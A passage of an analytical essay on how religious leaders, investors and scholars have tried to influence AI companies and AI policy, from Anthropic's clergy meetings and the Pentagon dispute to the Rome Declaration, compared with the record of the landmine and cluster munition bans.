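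If Olah thinks that a model might be able to suffer, he had good reason to say so to the advisers of a religious leader with more than a billion followers. It isn't obvious that he was serving the company's commercial interest. Talk of an inner life may make Claude more fascinating to customers, but the company would have a harder time selling Claude if it owed Claude duties.

The secrecy is harder to defend. A company may need nondisclosure agreements if it shows visitors unreleased research, but the agreements make it harder for scholars to compare what they heard or share it with their own communities. Anthropic described its outreach on 19 May, six days before the launch, in an article about the moral formation of AI systems. The article does not mention consciousness or moral status, which Dias describes as central to the private meetings.

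Anthropic has had some success in winning over its guests. Sullivan said that a year before her visit she would not have called it a company that cared about religious ethics. Afterwards she praised its "very intellectually curious people" and said it took religion more seriously than other technology companies she had talked to. Her opinion clearly improved, though she may simply have learned something true about the company. Green and other Catholic scholars have filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the US government, but they might well have done so anyway, because the company's refusal to let its models power autonomous weapons agrees with Catholic teaching.

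There is less sign of persuasion on consciousness. Hale describes Charles Camosy, a bioethicist at the Catholic University of America, as the professor who took the question seriously. Camosy had already argued in a book that Christians should extend their moral concern to animals, so he was more open than most Catholics to the idea that something other than a human could matter morally.

### Distraction, publicity or earnest questioning

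Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, thinks the turn to religion is at best a distraction and at worst "diverting attention from things that really matter". In her view, Silicon Valley naively expected to find universal ethical principles, discovered that there were none, and is now trying religion to deal with ambiguous cases.

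Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave her some grounds for this in 2025 when he said that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". An average makes little sense when traditions give opposite answers, because no religion teaches the midpoint. Catholic teaching allows doctors to withdraw a ventilator that has become a disproportionate burden to a dying patient, while many Orthodox rabbis allow them to withhold one but not to switch it off. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, adds that the idea of religion as a "rule book" comes from the scriptural faiths, meaning Judaism, Christianity and Islam. A company that looks for principles to extract will therefore favour those faiths and distort traditions built on ritual or relationships.

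Anthropic answers part of this by denying that it wants to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview. It says it is asking how good character forms, a subject on which monks and rabbis might have useful things to say even where they disagree about medicine. Chowdhury's charge of distraction is harder to test, since it depends on what the religious leaders would otherwise be doing. The American bishops, at least, are dealing with both technology leaders and lawmakers, according to Gina Christian (2026) in *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns*.

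Dylan Baker, the lead research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, makes a stronger objection. He argues that asking how to make AI good takes for granted that the companies will build it, when people should be asking "whether we want to be building these things at all". Anthropic invited people to its meetings to discuss Claude's character, and nobody has described a session on whether to train the next model. The company says later conversations will cover work, institutions and the distribution of power, which would address some of Baker's concerns, though people it invites may still find it awkward to tell it to stop building AI.

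Brian Boyd, the US faith liaison for the Future of Life Institute, sees "some aspect of PR" in the companies' outreach to religious leaders. But he also thinks the companies are belatedly recognising a moral obligation, and that some people inside them are asking sincerely. His institute wants governments to restrain companies like Anthropic, so he has no obvious reason to flatter them.

Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, doubts that it is worth trying to work out whether executives mean what they say. She would look at what they do and at their business incentives. This is a sensible way past the argument over ethics washing. Green denies that companies are doing it, on the grounds that religious thinkers would soon notice insincerity, but a sincere company can still ignore advice that costs it money.

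### Shareholders who need no invitation

Religious bodies often own shares through endowments and pension funds, and a shareholder can put a resolution to a company's annual meeting even if its managers object. American churches have done this since 1971, when the Episcopal Church backed Leon Sullivan's call for General Motors to leave South Africa. The resolution lost heavily, but the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of religious investors founded the same year, still files resolutions.

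In 2019 the Sisters of St Joseph of Brentwood, a Catholic order in New York, led a resolution asking Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to governments unless its board concluded that the technology did not threaten civil rights. It won 2.4 percent of the vote. A companion resolution, which asked only for an independent study of the risks, won 27.5 percent. Most large shareholders are fund managers, who are much more willing to support a request for information than a limit on what a company sells.

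In 2021, Microsoft agreed to commission an independent review of how its contracts with police and immigration authorities affect human rights. In return, investors, including faith-based ones, withdrew a resolution they had filed asking for the review. Because the company agreed in exchange for the withdrawal, the investors seem to have brought about a modest change that would not have happened otherwise.

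The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order of sisters, were among more than 60 investors behind another Microsoft resolution in 2025. Prompted by reports about the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's services, it asked the company to report on how well its checks prevent customers from using its products to abuse human rights. It won about a quarter of the votes at the annual meeting that December, a large share for a proposal the board opposed. Microsoft had cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit three months earlier, so the vote can't have caused that decision.

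Even a majority vote for such a shareholder resolution would usually be advisory. Resolutions also work poorly at Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, where the founders control most of the votes, and they can't be used at companies with no publicly traded shares. Anthropic's stock market listing would let religious investors file resolutions there, although under the rules in force in 2025 they would have to hold the shares for at least a year first. The advantage over a private dinner is that the request, the company's reply and the vote count are all public.

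### Tests that religious groups run themselves

Anyone who can use a model can test it. In 2025 Gloo, an American company that sells technology to churches, published the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a set of 1,229 questions about seven areas of life, including character, relationships, health, money, meaning and faith. Some questions have right answers, and other AI models grade the answers to the rest. Gloo combined the seven scores with a geometric mean, so a weak area lowers the overall score more than it would with an ordinary average. A model that scored 80 in six areas and 10 in the seventh would get 59 instead of 70.

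Gloo tested 28 models, and the best scored 72 out of 100. None did acceptably in every area, and faith, character and meaning were among the weakest areas. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the ranking is out of date, but the method is easy to repeat.

The results depend heavily on what Gloo thinks a good answer is. Suppose a user asks how to cope with a parent's death and the model suggests friends, routine and counselling. A grader looking for spiritual depth may mark the answer down, though a user without religious beliefs might find it odd to bring up prayer. The graders are language models and have their own biases, and Gloo has products to sell to people worried about secular chatbots.

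Other religious groups also plan to measure AI. Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, universities with Mormon, Baptist, Catholic and Jewish roots, are developing an evaluation together. In 2026 a multifaith summit in Athens launched Moral Compass, an initiative meant to convene, train and measure. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action* quotes the association's president, Walter Kim, saying that the previous year's joint statement in Rome had provided "a shared moral vocabulary". The statement's five principles are accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good. A May 2026 draft paper for the G20 Interfaith Forum (IF20) lists benchmarks, legislation and lawsuits among current best practices. It sets out the concerns of Catholics, Muslims, Hindus, Sikhs and others separately, which avoids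 Altman's averaging.

Religious bodies have the most authority when they test whether a model describes their own beliefs correctly. The Sikh Coalition can judge whether a chatbot has misdescribed a Sikh practice without a theory of human flourishing, and it can publish a list of errors without anyone's permission. A developer would probably be glad to fix them, much as chemical firms were glad to learn how to prevent explosions. After a poor score on character or on advice to the dying, a developer would have much less idea what to change, and could reasonably reply that other faiths would have marked the answers differently.

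## Did religious appeals change government policy on AI?

A government can make one rule for every company, which no shareholder resolution or benchmark can do. If religious appeals have had a large effect on AI, it should show up in laws and official decisions. This section grades religious influence as cited, plausible or absent. It is cited if a law, court or official names the religious source, plausible if religious people had access at the right time but no record ties them to the result, and absent if the documents and dates point to other causes. Even a citation is weak evidence that the appeal caused the decision, because an official can quote a pope in support of a decision made for other reasons.

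### What Italy and the FAO did next

Paola Pisano, who signed the Rome Call for Italy, lost her post when the government fell in February 2021. The Italian policy that most suggests the Call's influence came under the next government. Facial recognition is the one technology that the Call singles out, and in December 2021 Italy suspended facial recognition cameras in public places. It later extended the suspension to the end of 2025. But the suspension exempted the police and the courts, and the deputy behind it, Filippo Sensi, was responding to digital rights campaigners and to a dispute over cameras in the city of Como. The Call's influence on the measure is only barely plausible.

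Italy's data protection authority briefly blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. It acted under EU privacy law, so the Call did not influence the decision.

The clearest citation came from Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, who told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that the world needed to put "algorethics" into practice, using a word that the Rome Call had helped to spread. Two years later Italy became the first EU country to pass a general law on AI. The law sets out principles such as transparency and non-discrimination, reserves decisions in court cases for judges, and requires parental consent before children under 14 can use AI. It refers to the EU's AI Act but not to the Rome Call.

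The FAO has fewer results to show, partly because it advises governments and cannot regulate AI. In September 2020 it held an online event on AI and food with the Academy, Microsoft and IBM. The FAO tools shown there included a satellite system, older than the Call, that estimates how much water crops use. Qu Dongyu signed the Call as head of the FAO, and his signature did not commit its member states to anything.

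### Benanti as an adviser

Religious appeals can influence policy through the people involved, even when no official document cites them. Paolo Benanti has sat on more official bodies than anyone else connected with the Call. In late 2018, more than a year before the signing, Italy's economy ministry picked him as one of 30 experts to help plan a national AI strategy. In January 2024 he became chair of a government commission on AI and the news media, replacing former prime minister Giuliano Amato, who had resigned after Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni made clear that Amato's appointment had not been her idea. Meloni's government presented its AI bill that April. Benanti could plausibly have influenced it, but his commission dealt with journalism and publishing, a small part of what the law covers.

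Benanti was also one of 39 members of the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI. Its September 2024 report recommended an international scientific panel, and the General Assembly created one in August 2025. People had proposed such a panel for years, usually by analogy with the UN's climate panel, so it is hard to credit any one member with the idea.

Appointments like these are evidence that governments valued Benanti's advice, or at least his presence. But governments can choose advisers whose conclusions they expect to like. The minutes and drafts that would show whether Benanti changed anyone's mind are mostly not public.

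### The EU's AI Act and UNESCO's Recommendation

None of the AI Act's 113 articles or 180 recitals, which explain its purpose, mentions the Rome Call. The Act cites ethical principles from guidelines that the European Commission's expert group published in April 2019, ten months before the Rome Call was signed. The Commission also published its white paper on regulating AI nine days before the signing.

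The best case that the Call influenced the Act is the "duty of explanation". The Act gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that seriously affects them. The European Parliament pressed for this right during the negotiations, and David Sassoli, then the Parliament's president, had attended the Call's signing in Rome. But the EU's 2016 data protection regulation had already referred to explanations of automated decisions, and Sassoli died in January 2022, before the Parliament settled its position. The Act's text shows no influence from the Call, and it is doubtful that the Call influenced the drafting.

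Churches could also try to influence EU policy through the regular dialogue that the EU's treaties require it to hold with them, and through public consultations. The Catholic bishops' office in Brussels answered the Commission's consultation on its AI white paper. The bishops may have had some influence, but probably not much, since more than 1,200 others also responded.

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. Its preamble lists work by the EU, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G20 and others, but not the Rome Call. The members had decided to prepare the Recommendation before the Call existed, in November 2019. The two texts share principles because both drew on the same ideas.

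### The American fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. Christian conservative groups had opposed it, largely out of concern for children. The US Catholic bishops had sent Congress a letter of principles on AI on 9 June, while the ban was before the Senate.

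Because 99 senators voted against the ban, no single lobby can show that it decided the outcome. The ban's other opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-safety organisations and the music industry. The vote became lopsided only after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, abandoned a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years. Blackburn said the ban could let technology companies go on exploiting children, artists and conservatives. Her state is home to the country music business and had passed a law against AI imitations of singers' voices. It is plausible that churches influenced her on protecting children, but many secular groups wanted the same thing.

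The vote did not settle the matter. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Religious scholars publicly took a side in the largest dispute so far between an AI company and a government. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to American defence agencies under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses" of the models. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

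On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic challenged this in two courts on 9 March.

Days later, 14 scholars of Catholic theology and ethics defended Anthropic, calling it "a responsible and moral corporate citizen", according to OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown*. In their brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) say that they speak for themselves and not for the Church. Their main argument about weapons comes from the Catholic tradition on just war. An attack can be justified only if somebody has judged that the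 force is proportionate and spares non-combatants, and the scholars hold that only a human can make that judgement. On surveillance, they cite the Catholic principle that the smallest competent body should handle a decision, whereas mass surveillance moves the power to watch and judge people to a remote central authority.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was that current models are not reliable enough, a problem that better models might solve. The scholars would object even if the models were perfectly reliable.

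The courts have disagreed about the label, under two different laws, and neither ruling depended on whether autonomous weapons are moral. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) holds that officials punished the company for criticising them in public, denied it a fair hearing and exceeded their legal powers. Lin relies on briefs from trade associations and 38 people who work in AI to describe how the measures frightened others into silence. She also states that the department is free to choose another supplier.

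In Washington the scholars' brief had even less visible effect. The judges accepted it on 8 April along with seven others, in the same order that refused to suspend the label (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Two more briefs involved religious groups, one from the Faith Family Technology Network and one that the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility signed with a group of investors. On 25 September the court found "ample support" and upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

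Officials treated the dispute as a question of who commands the military. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, called Lin's March ruling "a disgrace". After the April order, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority does not belong to a technology company (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

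Religion therefore did not influence the government in this case. It didn't produce Anthropic's position either, because the two restrictions had been in the company's terms with the Pentagon from the start, well before it began meeting with clergy. The restrictions also have the same weakness as the psychologists' ban at Guantánamo, where other professions took over the work. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. To stop the military from using AI in this way, the scholars would need a law that covered every supplier.

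### How politicians received the encyclical

*Magnifica Humanitas* received much attention in Washington and in the industry. Within three weeks, the Jesuits of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders about what it meant for AI policy (Desciak, 2026, *Jesuits to Congress*). It was still gaining support among policymakers at the start of September (McLellan, 2026, *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*).

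Politicians can easily endorse the encyclical, so a bill that borrowed its wording, or a vote that somebody changed after reading it, would be much better evidence that it influenced policy. Brookings' *Pope Leo’s moral stance on AI could encourage greater oversight*, published before the encyclical, noted that the pope has a platform unlike any other leader's but that the effect of his remarks on governments was unclear. Six months after the encyclical, the effect is still unclear.

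Much of the argument has been about whether Pope Leo wants AI development to stop. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, points out that Leo was talking about the idea well before the uproar over a pause that September. In the encyclical, he defends "a slower pace in adopting AI" at times, as quoted in NTD's *Pope Says Slower Pace of Developing AI Might Be Needed*, although the headline changes "adopting" to "developing". Slower adoption doesn't require slower development, since a hospital can wait a year before letting a model read its scans while laboratories continue to train new ones.

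Pope Leo also makes broader appeals. *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo*, by the campaign group PauseAI, quotes him asking for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". He also told companies to end their race for dominance. These appeals are probably as close as the encyclical comes to what PauseAI wants, and they leave governments to decide what to slow, by how much and for how long.

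Not all Catholics who work on AI want the Church to try to slow it down. In 2025 Matthew Sanders, whose company builds Catholic AI tools, told Religion News Service that AI would not pause, mainly for geopolitical reasons. Brian Patrick Green, later one of the 14 scholars who backed Anthropic, thought the Church should speed up its own moral thinking rather than use its authority to slow AI.

### The Rome Declaration of July 2026

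The Rome Declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), turns the encyclical's themes into requests that a government could grant. It asks for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control and launch nuclear weapons. It also asks governments and companies to enable a "coordinated slowdown" of the most advanced AI, with shared ways to verify compliance. The declaration adds that no organisation should begin fully automated self-improvement of AI without the means to monitor and halt it.

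The assembly met from 14 to 16 July on the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo and signed the declaration at Rome's city hall. More than 30 Nobel laureates attended, according to Taboada and Torres Fonseca (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*. Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration* (2026) reports more than 200 signatories, but Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports more than 200 participants, including experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The published text does not list the signatories, so it is unclear whether the companies' staff signed. The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) confirms that Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and Denis Mukwege, a Congolese surgeon, signed.

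Many of the participants had once held power, but no government signed, and none is known to have proposed the treaty since. *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (Dumont, 2026) reports that Romano Prodi, a former Italian prime minister, told the meeting that rivalry between the United States and China made real international regulation much harder. Two weeks after the signing, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research. Clarke describes the two appeals in succession but does not suggest that the first caused the second.

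The request about nuclear weapons is the easiest to grant because several governments had already accepted most of it. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. A treaty would be worth having because it would make such statements binding. But the word "reckless" would cause trouble in a negotiation, because any nuclear power could say its own use of AI was careful. Governments that wanted to keep cluster munitions liked the phrase "unacceptable harm" for the same reason.

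### What only the Holy See can do

The World Council of Churches can send observers and statements to the United Nations, but it can't join a treaty. The Holy See has diplomatic relations with more than 180 states and is a party to the main treaties on nuclear weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. It is also a full member of the UN convention on conventional weapons, so it speaks as a state in the talks on autonomous weapons. It has objected to these weapons since 2013.

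The Holy See has used the same standing on AI in general. It was one of 11 states from outside the Council of Europe that took part in negotiating the Council's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, but the Holy See was not among the first to sign. At the UN, where it is an observer without a vote, one of its diplomats called in June 2026 for a "rigorous assessment" of AI's risks and benefits as the new scientific panel prepared its first report (Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘rigorous assessment’ of AI*).

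The pope also rules Vatican City, a state of fewer than a thousand people. In December 2024 it adopted its own rules on AI, which forbid certain discriminatory and manipulative uses and set up a commission to oversee them. This is the most direct case of Catholic teaching on AI becoming law.

### Quoting the pope

A sceptic would say that officials quote religious leaders when they agree with them and otherwise ignore them. Italy's conduct at the G7 fits this view well. Meloni invited Pope Francis to the June 2024 summit in Apulia, where he became the first pope to address G7 leaders at a summit. He praised the Rome Call and asked the leaders to work towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Hosting him brought Meloni prestige on a subject she had made a priority of Italy's G7 presidency, but the leaders' final statement did not call for a ban.

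Similarly, at the signing of the Rome Declaration, Rome's centre-left mayor, Roberto Gualtieri, echoed Leo's call for a "disarmed and disarming peace". He also called for a new model of development that would combine economic growth with social justice and environmental protection, which sounded much like his party's programme.

Quoting a religious appeal may still affect policy. Opponents can later hold a politician to the quotation, as campaigners did with American statements on landmines. The quotation may also make it easier for a legislator in a Catholic district who already leans towards regulation to vote for it. Such marginal effects would be easiest to see in an official who went against their own party or interest and gave a religious reason, but the record on AI has no clear example yet.

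The United States offers a fairly clear example of a government acting against a religious appeal. In May 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance, a Catholic convert, told a *New York Times* interviewer that the American government was not equipped to give full moral leadership on AI and that the Church was. Nine months later his administration blacklisted a company for refusing to let its models power autonomous weapons. The Holy See had opposed such weapons for more than a decade.

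## Did the landmine and cluster munition bans change conduct?

The Holy See wants a ban on autonomous weapons, but none exists yet, so nobody can know whether states would obey it. The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions came into force in 1999 and 2010, and states' conduct since then is well documented. Campaigners compile most of this record in two annual reports, Landmine Monitor and Cluster Munition Monitor. They have an interest in showing that the treaties work, but they also name members that break them. According to their figures, members changed their conduct a great deal, while states that have not joined changed theirs noticeably on mines and much less on cluster munitions. Both treaties have weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

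### Landmines since 1999

| | 1999 | In between | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that have ratified or joined | 71 | 166 (2025) | 162 (November 2026) |
| Governments using mines | 15 | 2 (2008–09) | 5 (2025–26) |
| Countries making mines or keeping the right to | 16 | 12 (about 2012) | 12 (2025) |
| Recorded casualties in a year | about 9,000 | 3,308 (2013) | 6,929 (2025) |

Government use of landmines fell quickly. According to Global Issues, the campaigners thought 15 governments had probably laid mines in 1999 but found only Myanmar and Russia doing so in 2008–09. The campaigners' 2026 report, summarised in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), lists Russia, Myanmar, North Korea, Iran and Ukraine as users. Of these, only Ukraine belongs to the mine ban treaty.

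Landmine Monitor (1999), the first edition, found that three early signatories of the mine ban, Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Senegal, had apparently used mines in 1998, after signing, and that Angola was still doing so a year later. Breaches by member governments then became rare. Yemen admitted that its forces had laid mines in 2011, and in July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying them along their disputed border, which Cambodia denies.

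The declines in production and trade are harder to attribute to the treaty, because much of the change came before it took effect. Fifty-four countries had made anti-personnel mines, and by early 1999 only 16 still did or reserved the right to. Of the 36 former producers that had signed, 19 had already restricted production before signing. Signing could therefore have changed policy in at most 17 of them, some of which may not have made a mine for years. Exports had largely stopped even earlier. Military specialists told researchers they had seen no major shipments since about 1995.

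Several governments stopped exporting landmines in the few years after the campaign for a ban began in 1992, while campaigners were pressing them to. Signing the treaty may have changed little for these governments, which seems to fit the selection argument that governments promise what they were going to do anyway. But the campaign may have done a lot to change their conduct before they signed.

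The evidence that the treaty itself changed conduct is strongest for stockpiles. Landmine Monitor (2025) counts 94 members that have destroyed all their mines, more than 55 million altogether. Italy held about 7 million in 1999 and has since destroyed them, apart from a few thousand kept for training. Armies also scrap old mines without a treaty. The United States destroyed 3.3 million and Russia half a million in the 1990s, but both kept millions more, whereas treaty members had to destroy nearly all of theirs within four years. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines, in 2008 and 2010, and still have mines.

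Landmine Monitor 1999 estimated that governments held more than 250 million antipersonnel mines, with China and Russia holding about 170 to 180 million of them. States parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed about 55 million, roughly a fifth of that total.

Casualties are a poor measure of whether governments keep the treaty. The numbers include people hurt by any leftover explosive, and they depend on wars, clearance and how thoroughly casualties are recorded. Susan Walker of the ICBL told VOA in 2001 that more clearance, better warnings to civilians and the end of several wars had all helped to reduce the toll, and that she did not know how much of the reduction was due to the treaty. The same caution applies to the doubling of the toll since its low in 2013. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, accounted for half of the casualties in 2025, and many of the Syrian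 victims were people returning to land mined during the civil war. Improvised mines, which armed groups make themselves, accounted for the largest group of victims in 2024.

Members have done worst at clearance. The treaty gives each member ten years to clear its land, with extensions. Of the 32 countries still working to a deadline, 26 have been working on clearance for 20 years or more. Most of them are poor, and many are at war or have recently been.

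### Cluster munitions since 2008

Members have complied better with the cluster munition ban than with the landmine ban. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) counts 112 member states and another 12 that have signed but not ratified. It reports no confirmed use by any member since governments adopted the text in May 2008. Cluster munitions were used in northern Mali, a member state, in May 2026, but the researchers could not establish who used them.

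Most of these states had no known use of cluster munitions to give up. ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) lists about two dozen governments known to have used them since the Second World War, and only seven have joined the ban: Britain, Colombia, France, Iraq, the Netherlands, Nigeria and South Africa. A perfect record among the other members tells us little, just as the orchestras in Downs and colleagues' example made few mistakes because the Haydn they played was easy.

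Stockpiles are again better evidence. Forty-two members once owned cluster munitions, and by the end of 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stocks, which came to 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. Germany alone destroyed nearly 574,000 munitions. Five countries, including Germany and Britain, had destroyed about 713,000 before the treaty took effect in 2010. Some of these were surely destroyed in preparation for joining, and some were probably old ammunition that an army wanted to get rid of.

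Britain and the United States fight in the same wars, but only Britain joined the treaty banning cluster munitions. Both used the weapons heavily in Iraq in 2003. After that, Britain stopped, and the United States is known to have used them only once, in Yemen in 2009. Because use had largely ended in both countries, the treaty's effect is easier to see in transfers. When Ukraine wanted cluster munitions in 2023, the United States sent them. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, cited the treaty and declined to do the same. Britain had finished destroying its stock ten years earlier, so it had none to send.

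Recorded casualties rose from 314 in 2024 to 1,063 in 2025, the second-highest figure since campaigners began counting, according to Humanity & Inclusion (2026). The 2024 figure excluded soldiers, but including them in 2025 explains only a small part of the increase. Ukraine accounted for 927 of the 2025 casualties.

### States that never joined

If the bans created stigma, states that had not joined them should have changed their conduct too. On mines, they did for about twenty years. By early 1999, 33 of the 34 countries known to have exported mines had at least declared that they had stopped, including 11 that had not signed the treaty. Israel stopped making mines in 1997 without signing. About 2012, the British group Article 36 observed that China, Russia and the United States owned most of the world's mines but were neither using nor transferring them, and that it knew of no transfer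 between states since the treaty. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch had already told reporters in 1999 that mines were no longer "just a standard weapon of war" (USINFO's *Landmine Monitor Report 1999* (1999)).

The end of the Cold War is another possible explanation for the decline in the mine trade. The Soviet Union and the United States had supplied mines to armies and rebels in Angola, Afghanistan and Cambodia, and they no longer had a reason to do so. But this doesn't explain why governments such as Pakistan and Singapore evidently thought it worth announcing formal moratoriums on a trade that was already shrinking.

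Cluster munitions carry much less stigma outside the treaty. Ten non-party states used them between 2010 and mid-2025. Eighteen countries have given up production, and all but Argentina have joined the treaty. Another 18 still make the weapon or refuse to rule out making it, and Ukraine is the only recent addition to that group, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a summary of the latest edition.

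Even so, non-party states often talk as if the rule applied to them. When a UN investigator accused Myanmar of using cluster munitions, its diplomats replied that the weapons did not meet the definition in the treaty, which Myanmar has not joined. Thailand used cluster munitions against Cambodia in 2025 and insisted that it had aimed only at military targets. Finnemore and Sikkink would call both excuses evidence of a norm, but the excuses did not protect the people who were attacked.

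Statistical tests of the treaties are hard to design because the treaties also influence non-members, and the natural method is to compare members with similar non-members. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made such a comparison for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2016. They adjusted for each government's estimated willingness to join arms control treaties in general, so that the result would not simply reflect which governments favor treaties. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

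The same method could understate the landmine treaty's effect if the treaty's stigma also restrained governments that didn't join. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every government had a 10 percent chance of laying mines in a given year before the treaty, and that the treaty cut this to 2 percent for members and, through stigma, to 5 percent for everyone else. Comparing the two groups would show a gap of three percentage points, although the real effect on members was eight. A study that ignored selection would instead overstate the effect by crediting the treaty with the restraint of governments that never wanted mines. A researcher would have to correct both errors using very few cases, since at most 15 governments laid mines in any of these years.

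### American policy on mines

The United States is the best case for studying stigma because it has stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty under five presidents and has repeatedly had to state its position.

| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Congress stops exports of anti-personnel mines |
| 1996 | Bill Clinton gives up mines that do not switch themselves off, except in Korea |
| 1998 | Clinton promises to join the treaty in 2006 if the army finds alternatives |
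| 2004 | George W. Bush drops the promise to join and keeps self-destructing mines |
| 2014 | Barack Obama limits use to Korea and ends production |
| 2020 | Donald Trump allows self-destructing mines anywhere |
| 2022 | Joe Biden restores Obama's limits |
| 2024 | Biden sends mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Pete Hegseth moves to lift the limits again |

Until 2024, American practice on anti-personnel mines was much steadier than presidential policy. American forces have not used these mines since the 1991 Gulf War, except in a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States has not produced any since 1997, and it kept its export ban for 32 years. Bush and Trump both gave commanders more freedom to use mines, but commanders did not use that freedom.

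Stigma is one explanation for this. Another is that American armies spent those decades attacking or patrolling, and mines are mostly used to hold ground. These explanations are hard to separate, though American troops also defended hundreds of bases in Iraq and Afghanistan, where minefields would once have been routine. Allies may also have mattered, since nearly every member of NATO had joined the treaty and an American commander who laid mines in a joint operation would have caused trouble for British or Dutch troops.

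The transfers to Ukraine in November and December 2024 broke the pattern. Officials stressed that the mines would become inert within days or weeks, and that Ukraine had promised not to lay them among its own civilians. Protesters at the members' five-yearly conference, held in Cambodia that week, pointed out that Ukraine was a member and had promised never to acquire mines.

### Investors and manufacturers

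Neither treaty binds companies directly, but campaigners found they could reach manufacturers through the people who finance them. The Dutch organisation PAX led this work on cluster munitions. It grew out of Pax Christi's Dutch branch and a peace council that the Dutch churches founded in 1966.

PAX and a Belgian partner published their first worldwide report on investment in cluster munition producers in 2009 and updated it regularly for about a decade. They identified the producers, then searched financial databases for the banks, insurers and funds that lent to them or held their shares. The reports listed these institutions in a "hall of shame" and those with strict policies against such investments in a "hall of fame". The 2016 edition found 158 institutions with about $28 billion invested in seven producers. The money was invested in whole companies, most of whose business had nothing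 to do with cluster munitions.

Norway's oil fund, one of the largest investors in the world, had already begun excluding makers of cluster munitions in 2005. A Dutch television documentary in 2007 embarrassed several pension funds into selling their holdings. Belgium banned investment in producers the same year, and about ten countries now have such laws, including the Netherlands since 2013. These laws turn an ethical preference into a legal duty for fund managers, who have to keep a list of excluded companies and can no longer decide case by case.

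The clearest evidence that investor pressure changed a manufacturer's conduct comes from Singapore, which has joined neither treaty. ST Engineering, the country's only maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2015 that it would stop making them. In a letter to PAX, its president, Tan Pheng Hock, gave investors' questions as part of the reason, writing that "we often get asked by the investment community" about the subject. But the pressure took a long time to work, since Norway's fund had excluded the company over landmines in 2002. Cluster munitions were also a small part of the large engineering group's business.

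Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company, bought the country's last producer of cluster munitions in 2018. The bank HSBC then sold its shares in Elbit, which insisted that it did not make the weapon. In 2020 Elbit confirmed to PAX that it had discontinued its subsidiary's cluster munitions.

Later events in Israel show the limit of pressure on a single firm. In September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) notes that this followed a 2020 announcement that the last known manufacturer had stopped production. The US Army had already chosen a shell based on an Israeli design that Elbit had said it was discontinuing.

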